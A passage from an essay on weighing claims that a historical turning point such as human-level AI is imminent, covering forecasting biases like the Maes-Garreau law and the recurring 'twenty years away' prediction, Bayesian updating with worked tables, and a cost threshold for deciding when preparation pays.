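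Older writers also thought their own times exceptional. *The illusion of moral decline* (2023) quotes the Roman historian Livy, who lamented "the dark dawning of our modern day" more than 2,000 years ago. Li Si, the Qin minister MacAskill cites, backed up his claim of "one moment in ten thousand ages" by warning the king that if he hesitated, his rivals would unite and nobody could ever conquer them. Li Si wanted a war, and the same argument would have helped him press for one in any century. A claim that a break is near is weaker evidence when the speaker needs people to believe it to get something done.

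Bellemare (2013) connects "chronocentrism", the belief that one's own generation is on the cusp of history, with a psychological study of how people see their own lives. People of all ages saw the present as a turning point, saying they had changed a lot in the past but would change little from now on. If people thought about history in the same way, they would underestimate coming breaks rather than overestimate them.

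The best data on how well people judge the importance of events as they happen come from diplomatic cables. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and Watts (2019) studied nearly 2 million cables that the US State Department stored between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09 percent, for the official record of American foreign policy. Risi and colleagues scored how important the diplomats had thought each cable was, based on its secrecy, its handling instructions and whether the sender had marked it for senior officials.

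The scores were informative. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. But when the score was used to pick out historic cables, it found 17 and wrongly flagged 753. Its likelihood ratio was about 25, which is very good, but historic cables were so rare that 98 percent of the flagged cables were ones the historians left out. A machine learning model that also used the text of the cables did better, but it still flagged 173 cables wrongly and only 27 correctly.

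### Do forecasters date the change to their own deaths?

People who predict a technological break have a reason to want it soon, since it might save their lives. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn 70. According to one colleague, the two years matched for every predictor.

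Maes never wrote up the talk, and the data are gone. Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) recounts the talk and proposes a general law that most favorable predictions about technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He also listed predictions of the Singularity himself and found that, if everyone lived to 100, half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime. This is much weaker than what Maes reported. A 40-year-old who lives to 100 has 60 years left, so almost any prediction for the next half century would fall within the predictor's lifetime.

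Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger version on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of those, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about 17 percent would have fallen there, so the excess is about three predictions.

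AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses a test that doesn't depend on life expectancy. If people predicted that AI would arrive around the time of their own deaths, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by about a year, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. In an edited version of the same collection, the correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

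This is good evidence against the law for human-level AI. But Maes looked at predictions of mind uploading, which would save a person from death much more directly, and AI Impacts thinks the law may still hold there. Schmidhuber's admission about 2040 shows that the temptation exists, but a forecaster should not dismiss a prediction about AI merely because its author hopes to live to see it.

### Always about twenty years away

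Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for another habit, predicting human-level AI in about twenty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 percent) put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next 75 years, about 13 percent would have fallen in any ten-year window. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that twenty years is the "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. The date is close enough to matter but far enough away that the predictor may have retired before anyone can check.

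The exact window deserves some suspicion, because choosing a window after seeing the data makes a cluster look stronger than it is. According to *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about the same collection, the usual stereotype of 20 to 30 years did not quite fit the data, but 15 to 25 years did.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, and many people remember the paper for this. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains with their agreement that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, not whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, among others, were in both groups.

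The correction doesn't change the count of 34 out of 95, because that count doesn't depend on who was an expert. Armstrong then sorted the predictors properly and found that the groups differed a good deal.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
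| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers may know more than others, but they probably also chose their field because they thought success was near. A survey of people trying to bring about a break will therefore tend to give an early date, even if none of them reasons badly.

The cluster at 20 years is a problem because the predictions were made over six decades, not all in the same year. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that predictions from before and after 2000 have similar waiting times, so the predicted date was receding by roughly a year per year, as it does when the moving-date test is applied to an exponential.

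Since 2020 this pattern has broken. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 it had moved up to 2033. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved earlier. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

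People who always say "twenty years" could not have produced that shift. But a date that comes 37 years closer in six years is not stable, and the Metaculus date had also moved back by two years in the year before February 2026. The forecasters were clearly responding to news, which is better than repeating a habitual answer, but they were all responding to much the same news.

### Updating on a single claim

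Suppose a forecaster's prior for a break within the next ten years is 1 percent, and then someone respected announces that one is coming. The forecaster estimates that such announcements come before 90 percent of breaks and in 30 percent of decades without one.

Out of 1,000 decades like this, 10 end in a break, and 9 of those have the announcement. Of the other 990, 297 have it too. The probability of a break is therefore

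9 / (9 + 297) = 2.9 percent

The claim has tripled the probability, and it is still very probably wrong. What MacAskill calls fishiness enters this calculation as the 30 percent.

A forecaster who raises the estimate on hearing a claim also has to lower it when nobody makes one. Only 1 of the 10 breaks comes without a claim, compared with 693 of the 990 ordinary decades, so silence would have lowered the probability to 0.14 percent.

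Now suppose the forecaster finds a sign that is ten times as likely before a real break as otherwise. It appears in 9 of the 10 decades with a break and in about 89 of the others, so the probability of a break when the sign appears is 9 / 98, or about 9 percent.

The prior matters at least as much as the sign. The table uses the 1 percent from the example and three priors based on the methods described earlier, converted to a ten-year period.

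| Prior for the next ten years | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (deBoer's count of years) | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1% (the example) | 2.9% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 3.8% (Gott's rule, for industrial growth) | 11% | 29% | 80% |
| 8% (Alexander's count of progress) | 21% | 47% | 90% |

Two people can agree about a piece of evidence and still end up at 0.03 percent and 47 percent because they started from different priors. Arguing about the evidence won't resolve that difference. Often they also have different events in mind. For example, deBoer was asking about the most important period in all of history, and Alexander about a change on the scale of farming or industry. A claim that "everything is about to change" could mean either, so the forecaster has to decide what would count as the break before choosing a row.

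### Checks that false claims usually fail

The most useful checks on a claim that a break is near are those that a false claim usually fails. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 3 because the announcement comes before 90 percent of real breaks and in 30 percent of ordinary decades. If it came before every real break, the ratio would rise only to 3.3. If it came in 3 percent of ordinary decades instead of 30 percent, the ratio would rise to 30.

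The numbers below are guesses, meant to show how four such checks differ. The last two columns give the factor by which the forecaster should multiply the odds.

| Check | Real approach passes | False claim passes | If passed | If failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date stays put as data arrive | 80% | 10% | × 8 | × 0.22 |
| The mechanism still operates | 95% | 40% | × 2.4 | × 0.08 |
| Earlier forecasts, recorded beforehand, came true | 60% | 15% | × 4 | × 0.47 |
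| A named observation could have refuted the claim and didn't | 90% | 30% | × 3 | × 0.14 |

Of the checks, a stable predicted date raises the probability most. Exponential and logistic curves fail this check given enough time, and so does a person who always says "twenty years". In the example, passing it would raise the forecaster's probability from 2.9 percent to about 19 percent. The check can take decades, though for AI a few years may be enough. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how the dates of more than a dozen named forecasters have moved since 2023, which makes the check easy to repeat.

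A missing mechanism lowers the probability the most and can be decisive, as it was for the 1960 population curve. In the example, it would reduce the probability from 2.9 percent to about 0.25 percent. Finding a working mechanism raises the probability only a little, because many false claims have one too.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest a test for a trend whose mechanism nobody knows. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores, and asks whether the trend would have survived. They thought Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have survived almost anything except a major catastrophe or the end of the market economy. Hanson's sequence of growth modes did worse, because it conflicts with many plausible beliefs about how societies develop. For example, if the industrial revolution depended on a lucky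 accident, its date can't be part of a pattern that predicts the next one.

They also distinguish work that needs only more money and effort from work that needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting when the first kind will be finished. Anyone who argues that AI will arrive when computers match the brain is assuming that no new idea is needed, and they found that predictors often didn't address this assumption.

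Recording forecasts beforehand matters because people remember correct forecasts better than wrong ones. It also gives forecasters feedback, and Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts do much worse at tasks when feedback is late or absent. Such records are starting to accumulate for AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, though most of them came through one newsletter and its social media account and tended to expect AGI soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series on the forum LessWrong, found that the predictions it had collected mostly overestimated progress. The METR employee who had underestimated AI "again" made the opposite error, so whether forecasters seem to overestimate or underestimate progress can depend on which forecasts are collected. Sarma and colleagues still count the shortage of resolved forecasts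 among the field's main weaknesses.

Anyone can name an observation that would refute their claim, so naming one is only weak evidence for it. The evidence is stronger when the observation could have happened and didn't. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out such tests for Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027. The post credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, and puts the probability that it comes true at about 6 percent. It defines "very powerful AI" so that the prediction can fail, and describes what would have to happen along the way. Readers can use these milestones to start updating before the final date.

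A forecaster should not simply multiply the factors in the table, because some of them are not independent. A curve with a working mechanism is more likely to keep the same predicted date, so those two checks partly count the same evidence, just as trends with a common driver do.

### When preparing pays

A break with a probability of 3 percent will probably not happen, but it may still be worth preparing for. Let L be the loss if the break comes and nobody has prepared, C the cost of preparing, and e the share of the loss that preparation prevents. Preparing pays if the probability p is high enough that p · e · L is greater than C, or

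p > C / (e · L)

Suppose a break would cost a country $1,000 billion, and it could prevent half of that loss by spending $20 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of a break is above 20 / 500, or 4 percent. The sign with a ratio of 10 meets that threshold because it brought the probability to 9 percent, but the respected person's announcement brought it only to 2.9 percent.

The effect of preparing, e, is easy to overlook. In Billet's study, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, that could mean spending a massive part of the national budget or declaring martial law. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less inclined to support prevention. Someone who thinks e is zero has no reason to prepare, however likely the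 break is. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general, that officials can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether anything they do would change it.

If the break would cost a thousand times as much and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 0.004 percent. Even deBoer's prior, raised to 0.01 percent by a single announcement, would exceed that. So a person can be nearly certain that no break is coming and still have reason to prepare. But the same arithmetic supports preparing for every catastrophe anyone can describe, which no country can afford. A country would have to rank catastrophes by how much loss each billion dollars prevents, and that again requires a decent estimate of p and e.

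The threshold already includes the money spent on false alarms. With the announcement, there are 33 false alarms for every real one, so preparing all 34 times costs $680 billion and saves $500 billion. With the better sign, there are about 10 false alarms for every real one, so preparing 11 times costs $220 billion and saves the same amount.

But this assumes that people respond to the eleventh alarm as they did to the first. Suppose 5 percent of the people still listening stop after each false alarm, and the savings shrink in proportion. After ten false alarms, 60 percent are left, so preparation saves $300 billion, which is still more than the $220 billion it costs. If 10 percent stop listening each time, 35 percent are left, preparation saves about $175 billion, and the policy loses money. An alarm that looks worthwhile on its own can therefore be a mistake if it makes people less likely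 to respond to a later one.

Officials can protect that trust by saying in advance what would justify a stronger response. Sarma and colleagues propose such triggers for AI, including systems that complete weeks-long software projects on their own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate of 26 percent for August 2026 measures something slightly different, but it suggests the second trigger may not be far off. Until a trigger is reached, officials can draw up plans and take cheap steps without telling the public that a break is imminent.

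Preparation also costs less than it seems to if part of it would be useful anyway. If $16 billion of the $20 billion went to things the country needed in any case, such as better hospitals or more secure computer networks, preparing for the break would cost only an extra $4 billion. The threshold would fall to 0.8 percent, so with a prior of 1 percent the country should start preparing before anyone claims that a break is near.
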